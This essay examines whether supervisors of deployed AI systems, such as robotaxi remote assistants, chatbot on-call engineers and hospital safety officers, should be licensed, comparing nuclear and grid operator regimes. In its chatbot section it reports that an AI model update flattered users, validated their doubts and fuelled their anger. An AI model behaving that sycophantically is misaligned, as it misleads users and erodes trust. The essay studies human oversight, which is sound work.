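# Professionalizing the people who supervise deployed AI systems

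## Who supervises AI systems in use, and what a profession would add

AI supervisors are people whose job is to monitor an AI system in use, tune it, or intervene when it goes wrong. Some work for the company that built the system (the provider) and others for an organisation that uses it (the deployer). A driverless-taxi company is usually both. The job exists because testing before release misses some problems. A model may be used in conditions its makers never tested, lose accuracy as the patients or equipment around it change, or behave in unintended ways after an update. Some laws now require human oversight, including the European Union's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk.

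People who supervise deployed AI systems usually have to satisfy only their employer, whereas people who run nuclear reactors and power grids must pass examinations before they start and keep training for as long as they hold the post. Whether AI supervisors should also have licences, common training and a professional body depends partly on their daily work, which varies more than the single label suggests.

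### A remote assistant for driverless cars

People still assist driverless cars remotely. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use these remote staff, and Waymo's reply (2026) describes the job in detail. When a car meets an ambiguous scene, its driving software sends a question to a pool of agents. An agent who has passed the company's test for that type of question answers it and returns to the pool. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path the car could take around an obstacle. The exchange takes seconds, and in most cases the software resolves the situation before the answer arrives.

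Waymo's agents cannot steer or brake a car, and the software can reject their advice. A team of senior agents in the United States deals with collisions, police and tow trucks. They can also prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, though nobody had used this tool outside training when Waymo wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Markey's office on his inquiry.

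Nor does a Waymo agent keep an eye on the traffic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and none of them monitors a car continuously. The company therefore rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. (The comparison is a pointed one, since American dispatchers must hold a federal certificate.)

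A wrong answer from a remote agent can still matter a good deal. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software sent an agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. No crash followed. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would disregard dangerous advice. That assurance is more credible when an agent proposes a path and the sensors show something in the way than when the agent supplies a fact about the scene that the software has requested.

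The work also includes responding to emergencies. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

Waymo does all of this on its own authority. It decides which questions an agent may answer, and its systems enforce the decision by giving each agent's account access only to the tools that agent has passed a test to use.

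### An on-call engineer for a chatbot

Software companies commonly keep engineers on call, in rotation, to respond to problems with a live service. For a chatbot, those problems include how the model talks to users as well as outages, and two companies have published accounts of fixing them.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI describes the repair in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours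 because they wanted to avoid causing other problems.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a slower case involving three changes to the company's coding assistant in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, to cut long waits. Users complained that the assistant had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the setting on 7 April. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

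The five weeks before the first reversal were partly Anthropic's choice, since it first tried making the setting easier to find. The rest of the delay had more to do with detecting the faults, which engineers can fail to do even with complete control over a model. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the faults. Anthropic credits users' reports with eventually finding them.

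Software is also taking over some of the supervision. When Anthropic re-ran its automated code review on the change that contained the bug, Claude Opus 4.7, one of its newer models, found the bug, but its predecessor did not.

In their accounts, both companies write "we" throughout, and neither identifies a role with the power to order a reversal. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an engineer on shift could have rolled back OpenAI's update that Saturday or had to wait for an executive.

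### A hospital clinical safety officer

In a hospital, the same kind of work can unfold over weeks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology department that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability for each scan. A radiologist also reads the scan and overrides the tool when it is wrong.

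The clinical safety officer instead monitors dashboards that total missed bleeds and false alarms across many patients, to catch drift, a gradual loss of accuracy that no one could see from a single scan. When a pattern emerges, the officer works out how it affects patients, who may be getting unnecessary treatment or missing treatment they need.

In the sketch, people other than the officer restrict the tool. A radiology governance committee limits it to certain groups of patients, while a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues offer this as a simplified example, and real hospitals may well divide the work differently. But it is plausible that one person would see the problem and others would have the power to act on it, which matters for any scheme that would examine and license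 only the person who sees it.

### What good oversight requires

The hospital example illustrates a general framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and others. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. They measure its success by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice an error does not count. An organisation has to designate people for the role, train them and give them a place in its structure.

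The framework places an oversight layer, with its own people, tools and rules, around the task itself (the software, the people who work with it and the rules they follow). This layer usually needs to be split into at least three.

- Real-time oversight is watching individual outputs and halting, changing or overriding one before it does harm. The radiologist who corrects a report is doing this.
- Systemic oversight is watching behaviour in aggregate and then retuning, retraining or restricting the system. The safety officer and the chatbot engineer both belong here.
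- Compliance oversight enforces law and contract. A hospital compliance officer might use patients' reports to order a retraining.

One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who overrides a single AI reading may also report a run of similar errors to whoever handles systemic problems.

Supervisors at every level follow the same loop. They monitor the system, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do, and then intervene or deliberately do nothing. An intervention changes the system, and they then monitor the changed system.

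Waymo's remote assistant fits this scheme badly. The agent watches nothing until a question arrives, so the driving software performs the first step of the loop and part of the second. An agent who answers a question about a school bus is arguably helping to drive rather than supervising the driving. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter to Markey that its staff monitor the fleet as well as answer requests. If the two companies' descriptions are accurate, a single licence for "remote assistants" would cover two somewhat different jobs.

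Under the framework, monitoring works only if the right information reaches the supervisor in time and the supervisor notices it and reads it correctly. The first condition was not met for Anthropic's engineers, because the evidence reached them blurred. The agent in Austin either missed the information or misread it, and the NTSB has not determined which.

To intervene, a supervisor needs the authority to act, the skill to do it, the willingness to bear the consequences, an accurate understanding of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination with the others. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. The supervisor also needs a feasible intervention, one that addresses the risk soon enough and without unacceptable drawbacks. OpenAI, for example, could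 fix its system prompt overnight but needed another day to restore the old model.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) includes a shorter list proposed by the philosopher Sarah Sterz and co-authors. By this list, an effective overseer has causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise the risk), self-control (being rested and sober) and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly).

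Faas and colleagues also ran four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. They often tried to check every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they asked for a clear statement of their role and responsibilities. The groups were small and none of the participants supervised AI for a living. Even so, knowing the subject thoroughly was not enough for them to know how to oversee a machine working in it. Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who can judge an output because they know the field, from oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. A profession of AI supervisors would need a body of knowledge about detecting those failures.

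### Licences, certificates and the marks of a profession

Four institutions come up repeatedly in this debate and are easily confused. A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do a job, such as practising medicine. Certification is a recognised body's statement that a person has met a standard, and it is voluntary unless a law or an employer requires it. Accreditation is approval of an organisation or a training programme, such as a medical school, and never of a person. A professional body is a membership organisation that sets standards of competence and conduct for an occupation and may discipline its members.

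A credential's official name is a poor guide to whether the law requires it. American aircraft dispatchers must by law hold a "certificate", which makes it a licence in this sense, whereas Waymo's "certification" of its agents is the company's internal test.

Most definitions of a profession include a body of knowledge that takes time to learn, controlled entry, a code of conduct, discipline for those who break it, and some independence from the employer. AI supervisors have some of these features. The best public evidence concerns remote assistants and comes almost entirely from the companies themselves. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their staff intervene.

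A shared body of knowledge has begun to form in automated driving. In 2023 an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published a best practice for remote assistance that includes guidance on training. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, pushed for it and follows it. OpenAI and Anthropic mention no equivalent in their accounts for the people who watch their models.

Each company sets its own entry requirements. Aurora asks for a US driver's licence, five years of driving history, a clean record and a drug test, then trains recruits in its own course. Waymo's letter lists lectures, shadowing, simulations built from recorded events, supervised work on live requests and a test for each type of question, with recertification every six months. Markey's office found no federal standards for any of this, though Zoox cites a California rule on training.

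The only true licence involved is a driving licence. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, which troubles Markey's office. In its report, the office also asks whether the agent in the Austin case had an American licence. That agent was working in Michigan, so probably did. Five other vehicles, presumably with licensed drivers, passed the same bus. A driving licence shows that someone once demonstrated they could drive, which is a different skill from reading a scene correctly on a screen, within seconds, for a car they are not sitting in.

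The companies enforce their own rules of conduct. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor and tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. It decertifies an agent immediately for a mistake and requires remedial training before the agent returns. Tesla takes staff off live work for coaching when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. These sanctions apply only within each company, though. An agent whom Waymo decertifies loses access to Waymo's tools, but no professional register records the decertification for the next employer to see.

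Independence is the least common of the five. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report safety concerns, which is useful, but the promise comes from the employer itself. At OpenAI, some expert testers said before the April release that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The testers were judging a model before release, so they were not AI supervisors in the sense used here, but like many supervisors, they could object to a decision without having the power to stop it.

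Outside checks are rare, and they assess programmes. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote-assistance operation against industry best practice and spent several days at one of its sites. The audit was close to accreditation, but it did not certify individual agents.

Clinical safety officers have more professional structure than the other two groups, but it comes from their existing clinical professions. In England, the 2018 version of the health service's standard DCB0160 required hospitals that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer with a current registration as a clinician. The officer therefore answers to the code and disciplinary body of medicine or nursing, which were not designed with model drift in mind. On-call engineers have no similar structure to rely on, because most countries don't require a licence to practise software engineering.

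The institutions of a profession would help meet some of the conditions for good oversight but not others. Examinations and requalification would help with skill, fitness rules with self-control, and a code backed by real discipline with motivation. A professional body might also lend some authority to a supervisor who wants to stop a system over a manager's objection. But none of these would put better information on the supervisor's screen or cut a 24-hour rollback to an hour. Those improvements depend on the companies that build and run the system.

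### Four positions

The first position is that the law should license individuals, so that no one may supervise a high-risk AI system without passing an examination and requalifying at intervals. The second is to build a professional academy, with a common curriculum, realistic practice and a body to maintain standards, while leaving entry to the job open. The third is that the law should hold employers responsible for competent oversight and let them decide how to recruit and train. The fourth is to avoid credentials. Its supporters argue that established firms would take control of the body that writes the rules and use it for their own benefit, that qualified people are already scarce, and that any syllabus would soon be out of date.

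Most existing proposals were written for related occupations, namely the engineers who build AI systems, the auditors who inspect them, the professionals who use them, or the operators of power stations and grids. Their arguments apply to supervisors of deployed AI only as far as the jobs are alike, and often they are not. An auditor can take weeks over a judgement that a remote assistant makes in seconds, and an update can suddenly change how an AI system behaves, which does not happen with a reactor.

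One proposal does address AI supervisors directly. With his report, Senator Edward J. Markey announced a bill that, according to his office, would set standards for remote assistants' qualifications, where they may work, and the communication delay between them and the car. It would not cover chatbot engineers or clinical safety officers.

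## The case for licensing individuals

Supporters of licensing argue that the public cannot judge some kinds of work for itself. Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, made this argument in the Law Gazette in late 2023. They point out that societies often regulate a job when it requires expertise that outsiders find hard to understand and is dangerous when done badly, which is why surgeons need a licence. In their view, designing AI systems that diagnose cancer or decide on benefits claims meets both conditions, yet anyone may do it.

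Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the argument at greater length in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who either do not know how to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, though hospitals had already begun using similar tools. Sharma thinks engineers would have been slower to sell these tools if they could have lost their livelihood over basic errors.

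A licensed professional also owes a duty to people who never hired them. Courts came to hold accountants liable to outsiders who relied on a careless audit, and Sharma wants AI engineers to face the same kind of claim. A disciplinary tribunal might help where a court cannot. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The lead engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and argued afterwards that each engineer answered only for their own part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would give the same responsibility to whoever gives final approval to an AI product.

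A licence that someone can lose also gives that person a reason to refuse an unsafe order. A hospital cannot make a physician see twice as many patients a day if the care would become negligent, because the physician would be committing malpractice. Sharma expects a licensed AI engineer to be able to refuse an employer on the same grounds. The employer would also have a reason not to insist, since it would probably be paying for the engineer's malpractice insurance and could be liable itself.

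### Whom the proposals would license

None of the main proposals is aimed primarily at AI supervisors. Sharma would license engineers who build commercial AI products but exempt academic researchers and open-source contributors. A federal board of engineers and lay members would decide which tasks need a licence. Sharma expects the list to include configuring a model and leaves open whether it should include testing one. An on-call engineer who rewrites a chatbot's system prompt might therefore need a licence, but someone who remotely assists driverless cars would not.

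Turner and Goodman would regulate "an individual who develops AI systems in the course of business", whatever that person's job title. They borrow this approach from British financial regulation, which covers people by what they do because their titles and backgrounds vary so much. The approach would also suit AI supervisors, whose titles and backgrounds vary too, although Turner and Goodman's definition leaves them out.

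*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) contains the closest proposal to a licence for supervisors. It proposes that the law create an "AI Architect" who must sign off certain systems at set points in development and deployment. The rest of the team would need no licence. The architect would have to carry insurance and answer to a regulator, and in the worst cases a court could strike them off the register. Their duty to the public would outrank their employer's instructions, and dismissing them for carrying out that duty could count as wrongful dismissal.

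To show that such a profession would not be unusual, NiFhaolain and colleagues reviewed the 229 regulated professions listed for Ireland in a European Commission database. They found 69 whose members must carry professional indemnity insurance. All 69 involved a risk to health, safety or people's rights, and AI can harm all three. The survey shows that AI work resembles occupations Ireland already regulates, but it does not test whether regulation made those occupations safer.

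The Dublin group drew on a draft of the EU's AI Act that required competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, and they suggest that an architect could fill this role. The fit is only partial, because an architect would approve a system before it goes live and again after a substantial change to it or its surroundings, whereas a hospital's clinical safety officer has to notice when the system gets worse even though nobody has changed anything.

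Another idea is to license users of AI the way drivers are licensed. Anyone who wanted to use a powerful AI system would first take an online course in safety and ethics, perhaps five to twelve hours long, and pass an exam. The company offering the system would have to check for the permit. The scheme is aimed mainly at misuse. It would cover a radiologist who uses an AI tool, along with millions of people who don't supervise AI systems. A few hours of general instruction would teach the radiologist little about spotting that tool's errors.

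### How well the argument fits supervisors

The argument that clients cannot judge competence is weaker for supervisors than for surgeons, because employers can test supervisors in a way that patients cannot test surgeons. Waymo, for example, tests its agents on each type of question. But the people put at risk cannot judge the agents' work. The children boarding the school bus in Austin had no contract with Waymo, and their parents could not have found out how reliable its agents were, since Waymo would not disclose even how often they intervene. The case for licensing supervisors therefore depends mostly on harm to third parties, and on doubt that employers will test staff as strictly as those third parties would want.

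In most of Sharma's examples of refusing unsafe orders, a professional declines to do something, such as see too many patients or build a bogus hiring tool. But an AI supervisor may well come into conflict with management by wanting to stop a system that the manager wants to leave running. A licence does not give anyone the power to roll back a chatbot. The law or the employer would have to grant that power separately, much as the Dublin proposal gives the architect the power to block a launch by withholding a signature.

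However, supervisors do get orders that they could usefully refuse. A manager might tell a remote assistant to cover more cars than one person can handle, or tell a safety officer to keep signing reports while the monitoring dashboard is broken. These cases are close to the hospital example, and the threat of losing a licence could make it easier for the supervisor to refuse.

### How a reactor operator earns and keeps a licence

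Sharma lists the American reactor operator's licence among the precedents for a federal AI licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues it under Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Operators' Licenses*, 1987, amended many times since). Anyone who works the controls that directly affect a reactor's power needs an operator's licence, and anyone who directs that person's work needs a senior operator's licence. Trainees may handle the controls only while a licensed operator is present and directing them.

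The company that runs the plant must ask the NRC to examine the applicant, and must also certify that the applicant has completed the company's training and show that it needs another operator. The applicant must have carried out at least five significant manoeuvres that change the reactor's power or the state of its chain reaction, at the plant or on a simulator of it. A physician checks that the applicant has no condition likely to cause dangerous errors, and repeats the check every two years.

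The written exam samples 14 topics, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. Senior operators face seven more, including how to choose the right procedure when something goes wrong. The questions come partly from a systematic analysis of what operators at that plant do. The company may write and mark the exam, but the NRC must approve it first.

Applicants then take an operating test, which combines a walk through the plant with exercises, usually on a simulator. They must recognise and respond to alarms, control the reactor in normal and emergency conditions, and work as part of the control-room team. They must also know who decides whether to activate the emergency plan. The simulator has to behave as the real plant would, including in accidents. When applicants use it for their required manoeuvres, it must also model the reactor's most recent fuel load. Applicants must wait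 two months to reapply after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after each further one.

The licence lasts six years and covers a single plant. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the job. Requalification is continuous, with each training programme lasting up to two years and the next beginning promptly afterwards. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. Those who fail may have to retrain before they return to licensed work.

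The NRC can suspend or revoke an operator's licence for a false statement in the application, a breach of the licence's conditions, illegal drug use, or any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation. The operator therefore has something personal to lose, as Sharma wants.

The reactor licence also differs from Sharma's in being tied to an employer. Sharma wants engineers to be able to leave a large company and take their credentials with them. A reactor operator cannot get a licence without an employer's request, and the licence expires when the job ends. The NRC may waive parts of the examination for someone with recent experience at a comparable plant, but that person still needs a new employer to vouch for them. An operator who loses the job after falling out with management therefore loses the licence too. Part 55 also contains no express right to refuse an order. The reactor licence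 is good evidence that a government can examine people thoroughly for a dangerous control-room job, but much weaker evidence that a licence makes them independent.

The licence is tied to one plant because plants differ and the test has to match the equipment. AI systems differ too, and the same system can change within a week. A portable licence for AI supervisors could cover only what the systems have in common, so someone would still have to test each supervisor on the specific system they oversee.

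These steps were still in force in July 2026, but the NRC is revising parts of the programme. *Operator Licensing Program Office Update* (Anderson, 2026) lists new rules being prepared in response to a 2025 executive order on reforming the agency and to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing. Each NRC regional office has been expected to write at least one examination a year, but under the planned change it would do so only when needed. Staff are also working on guidance for reactors that people run remotely or that largely run themselves, while Part 53, a separate 2026 rule, covers new reactor designs. Anderson, who heads the NRC's operator licensing branch, also warns plants that some questions in the agency's own bank on reactor fundamentals may be too easy or badly constructed, a sign that writing a good test is hard even with a stable technology and decades of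 practice.

### Certificates for grid operators

The people who balance electricity supply and demand across North America work under a looser scheme. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, runs their certification examinations. A working group of specialists from across the continent surveys certified operators about the tasks their job involves. The group uses the results to write a content outline for each examination, and every question must correspond to a task in the outline. Working operators then write and update the questions with help from specialists in test design.

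NERC offers four examinations because control room staff do different jobs. One is for staff who oversee reliability across a wide area, one is for those who run transmission lines, one is for those who balance supply and demand, and one combines the last two. To keep their certificates, holders must complete NERC-approved continuing education every three years.

This certification would be voluntary without NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard (PER-003-2), which requires grid companies to staff every real-time post that affects reliability with someone who holds the right certificate. The certificate therefore works as a licence, although the legal duty falls on the employer. An uncertified person may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same post, who remains responsible for it. Companies must keep lists of posts, copies of certificates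 and work schedules so that an auditor can check who was on duty. Leaving even one post without a certified operator is a severe violation, because the standard has no lesser grade.

NERC examines only what all grid operators need to know, and leaves the rest to their employers. A companion standard, *Operations Personnel Training*, requires each company to list the real-time tasks specific to its system, base its training on that list, and verify that each operator can perform the tasks. Nothing in PER-003-2 limits a certificate to one employer, so an operator can take it to a new job and learn the new company's system there. That is closer to the portable licence Sharma describes, but no outside examiner watches the operator handle a simulated emergency, as one would at a nuclear plant.

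This division of work is probably the more useful of the two models for AI supervisors. A common examination could cover how AI systems fail and how to respond, while employers train and test people on their own tools. But this would depend a good deal on employers' honesty, and the argument for licensing starts from doubts about that.

### What the examinations had missed

Accidents shaped both schemes. Three Mile Island is awkward for supporters of licensing because everyone at the controls already held an NRC licence. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the valve a signal to close, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed. Pressure in the cooling system was falling, but the water level shown on their instruments was rising, so they believed the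 system held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), described the crew's training as greatly deficient. Yet the plant's training programme met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standards at the time, and its candidates had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations.

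The Kemeny commission found several gaps in what those measures covered. Training dealt adequately with normal operation but gave too little attention to serious accidents. Candidates could fail the sections on emergency procedures and equipment and still pass if their average was high enough. The simulator the crew trained on could not show water level rising while pressure fell, so they had never practised with the combination of readings that misled them. Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, had made much the same mistake in 1977 without serious consequences. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer saw the danger and urged better instructions for operators, but the warning never reached the crew in Pennsylvania.

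The examinations had tested whether operators understood how the plant's designers expected it to behave, but not what they would do when instrument readings pointed to a false explanation. AI supervisors also face misleading evidence, as Anthropic's engineers did when they wrongly attributed users' complaints to normal variation.

In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to set requirements for simulator training and requalification examinations, and the main overhaul of Part 55 followed in 1987. Much of the current rule seems to respond to Kemeny. Its exercises for operators' continuing training include ones on large and small losses of coolant and on how the cooling system behaves when its water reaches boiling point. Operators must do these exercises every year unless the NRC has approved another programme based on an analysis of the job. Simulators must reproduce accident conditions. The nuclear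 industry also set up its own training institute, INPO, and plants changed their control rooms and procedures, so nobody can attribute later improvements in safety to the licence alone.

The second accident began in Ohio on 14 August 2003, when a series of power-line failures spread, eventually too fast for anyone to control, into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. At one utility, FirstEnergy, the alarm software had stopped working without warning, and for more than an hour operators did not know that they were losing track of their own network. *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), a proposal by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, reports the findings of a joint American and Canadian task force. The task force concluded that poor training for emergencies had contributed to operators'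 failure to grasp the situation and declare an emergency "while operator intervention was still possible".

The task force called for stronger training and certification. FERC later noted that it also wanted companies to train operators, their IT support staff and both groups' supervisors to recognise when automated systems were behaving abnormally. Recognising such behaviour is very nearly what AI supervisors do. The recommendation also suggests that licensing only the person at the screen would leave out people whose mistakes matter as much, such as the technicians who maintain the monitoring software.

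The first version of PER-003 took effect in April 2005. In 2007 FERC approved it along with 82 other standards, which gave them the force of law. In 2010 FERC approved rules requiring companies to give every system operator emergency training. NERC rewrote PER-003 in 2011, and the 2018 revision added only a footnote.

Supporters of licensing can reply that both accidents exposed bad tests and poor training, which a regulator can correct everywhere through a licensing system. Once the NRC had learned what to examine, it could require every reactor operator in the country to prove that they knew it. Without licences, each company would have to learn from the accidents on its own, and the engineer's unheeded warning after Davis-Besse shows how easily a company can fail to do so. Sharma adds that no profession has standards complete enough to prevent every error, and that minimum standards are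 still worth having.

This is a fair answer to the charge that licensing failed at Three Mile Island, but it is less reassuring about timing. The NRC already licensed operators when the Davis-Besse incident happened, and it did not use the licence to spread the lesson. The correction came after a partial meltdown, and the overhaul of the rule took eight years. A licence lets a regulator act on what it has learned, but somebody still has to collect reports of near misses and turn them into exam questions. The economic studies, which cover many more occupations than these two, address whether licensing raises the quality of work in general.

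### A licence for remote assistants

The easiest licence to imagine is one for remote assistants to driverless cars, because their job is well documented and their mistakes can injure strangers within seconds. The licence could follow the rules for power grid operators on who is covered and how to enforce it, and the rules for nuclear reactor operators on how to test people.

The law would define the posts by function, as Turner and Goodman suggest. It would require a licence for anyone who answers a question that may affect how a car moves, proposes a path for it or drives it remotely, but not for someone who only checks whether the cabin is clean. As under PER-003-2, the company would have to staff every covered post with a licensed person and keep a log of who answered each request. Trainees could work only alongside a licensed agent who took responsibility for their answers. Placing the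 duty on the company would make the rule easier to enforce when agents work overseas.

A survey of working agents at several companies would show which situations they meet and which errors do the most harm. The common examination would probably include school buses, emergency vehicles, railway crossings, roadworks and police directing traffic by hand. It would also cover what cameras and other sensors tend to miss, how delays in the video feed can mislead, and when to refer a question to someone more senior. Candidates would have to pass each dangerous category separately, so that a good score on roadworks could not make up for a poor one on school buses. A second part would cover each company's own tools, because a Tesla employee who can drive a car remotely needs skills that a Waymo agent does not.

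The simulator could replay recorded events under realistic time pressure, as Waymo's training already does. An outside examiner would choose the scenes and include some in which the software's question suggests the wrong answer, or in which the picture is too poor to support any answer. Rare events could come up far more often than they do on the road. The simulator would need to run the current version of the driving software, just as a reactor simulator has to match the latest load of fuel. That would be harder here, since reactors usually go more than a year between refuellings and driving software changes much more often.

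Waymo's six-month interval would be reasonable for a simulator test, and a longer written exam might come every two years. Agents would also need to work a minimum number of hours on live requests to stay active, and to take a short test whenever an update changed the kinds of questions they receive.

Most grounds for removal could come from Part 55: lying on the application, working under the influence of drugs or alcohol, or conduct that endangers people. A single honest mistake would lead to retraining, because agents who expect to lose their livelihood over one error have a strong reason to hide it. A public register would record suspensions, so that an agent who lost a licence at one company could not start work at another the following week. The law would also have to protect an agent who replies "I can't tell" and leaves the car where it is, even if the car blocks a road and the manager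 is unhappy.

Such a scheme would be expensive for the number of people it covered. Waymo's shifts of about 70 agents suggest a workforce of a few hundred, and a job survey, an examination and a set of simulator scenes cost much the same to develop for a small occupation as for a large one. The scheme also wouldn't rule out another mistake like the one in Austin, since under Waymo's system the agent who answered "No" should already have passed the company's test for that type of question. But after such a mistake, the examiner could add the scene to the next test for every company's agents.

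## The case for a professional academy without a licence

An examination can test only knowledge that somebody has already worked out and written down. Emery Roe, a policy researcher who has spent years observing control rooms, thinks that much of what their staff know has never been worked out or recorded in this way. In the essay *A National Academy of Reliable Infrastructure Management* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, August 2021), Roe proposed a national academy to collect, study and pass on this knowledge. It would serve the people who run power grids, water supplies, pipelines and air traffic from hour to hour. Roe did not ask for a licence or a compulsory examination.

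The essay followed the collapse of the Texas power grid in February 2021 and the ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May. Congress was discussing a large plan to build and repair infrastructure, and Roe complained that the plan left out the people who keep infrastructure running. Roe and the political scientist Paul Schulman call these people reliability professionals, a term that covers control-room operators and their support staff.

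### What the academy would study

Roe believes that engineers, economists and modellers undervalue control-room operators. One engineer told Roe that operators were "Neanderthals", and others said they were not really experts. Part of the reason is that engineers tend to treat a system as either working or failed, and modellers often look for the worst case, in which everything fails at once. Operators do their most skilled work in between, when a service is disrupted but they can still restore it. Accounts of operator error are common and help to sell new software, but hardly anyone counts the disasters that operators prevent.

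The academy's first subject would be early signs of failure. Brownouts often come before blackouts, and some levees seep long before they give way. Operators watch for several such signs at once, and Roe thinks regulators and computer models give them too little weight. The academy would also study how failures spread from one system to the next. After an explosion at a gas reservoir, investigators look for the cause, but according to Roe, no regulator is responsible for finding out how the loss affected the power stations that burn the gas, or the waterworks and refineries that depend on those power stations.

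The academy would also test new technology by asking whether it gives control-room operators more options or fewer. Roe says that none of the many operators interviewed opposed a change that gave them more options, whereas some engineers and consultants ignored the question and attributed operators' objections to "resistance to change". Although the academy could not stop a company from installing software too early, it could record what happened afterwards.

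This "reliability matters" test is easy to apply to AI. A tool that lets an on-call engineer restore the previous day's version of a chatbot in five minutes passes, and an update that takes a day to undo fails. But the test leaves out how well people use the options they have. Waymo's remote agents have fewer options than Tesla's staff because Waymo does not let them steer or brake, yet steering a car over a delayed video link may be more dangerous than leaving it to the software. To find out whether an extra option makes anyone safer, an academy would need accident records as well as operators' opinions.

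Chris Ansell, who directs the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, similarly asks in *The AI Two-Step* whether AI will extend human abilities or replace them. He borrows a distinction from research on bureaucracy. Some organisations design technology so that they need as little as possible from their employees, and when it breaks they have to call in a specialist. Others design it so that the people using it can see how it works, step in and repair it. An AI supervisor in the first kind of organisation might have excellent training but no opportunity to use it.

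### The research behind the proposal

Roe's proposal grew out of research on high-reliability organisations, which have far fewer serious accidents than one would expect from such dangerous work. The early studies looked at places such as aircraft carrier flight decks. *High Reliability Management*, by Schulman and Roe, then drew on a long study of California's electricity grid, which has to stay in balance while demand, weather and equipment change.

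The researchers learned from the grid, as they could not have from a nuclear plant, that operators can produce a steady supply by varying what they do. A nuclear plant keeps its surroundings steady. It has guards at the gate and usually runs at constant output whatever the demand, so its staff can rely on standard procedures. Grid operators can't keep the weather steady, so they need at least as many possible responses as there are kinds of disturbance. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2017), a paper from the same line of research, describes this as high variance in the inputs, low variance in the output, and high variance in the process that connects them.

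Supervising a chatbot is more like running the grid than running a reactor in this respect, because users can type anything. This is a reason to be careful about copying the reactor operator's examination, much of which tests knowledge of one plant and its procedures.

On this account, good operators have two main skills. They recognise patterns across the whole system, and they build up a stock of "what if" scenarios to act on. Their knowledge lies between the engineer's design principles and the memory of one particular fault. The paper also distinguishes four modes that operators work in as conditions change.

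| Mode | Conditions | What operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Just-in-case | Routine operation, many options | Explore alternatives before they need them |
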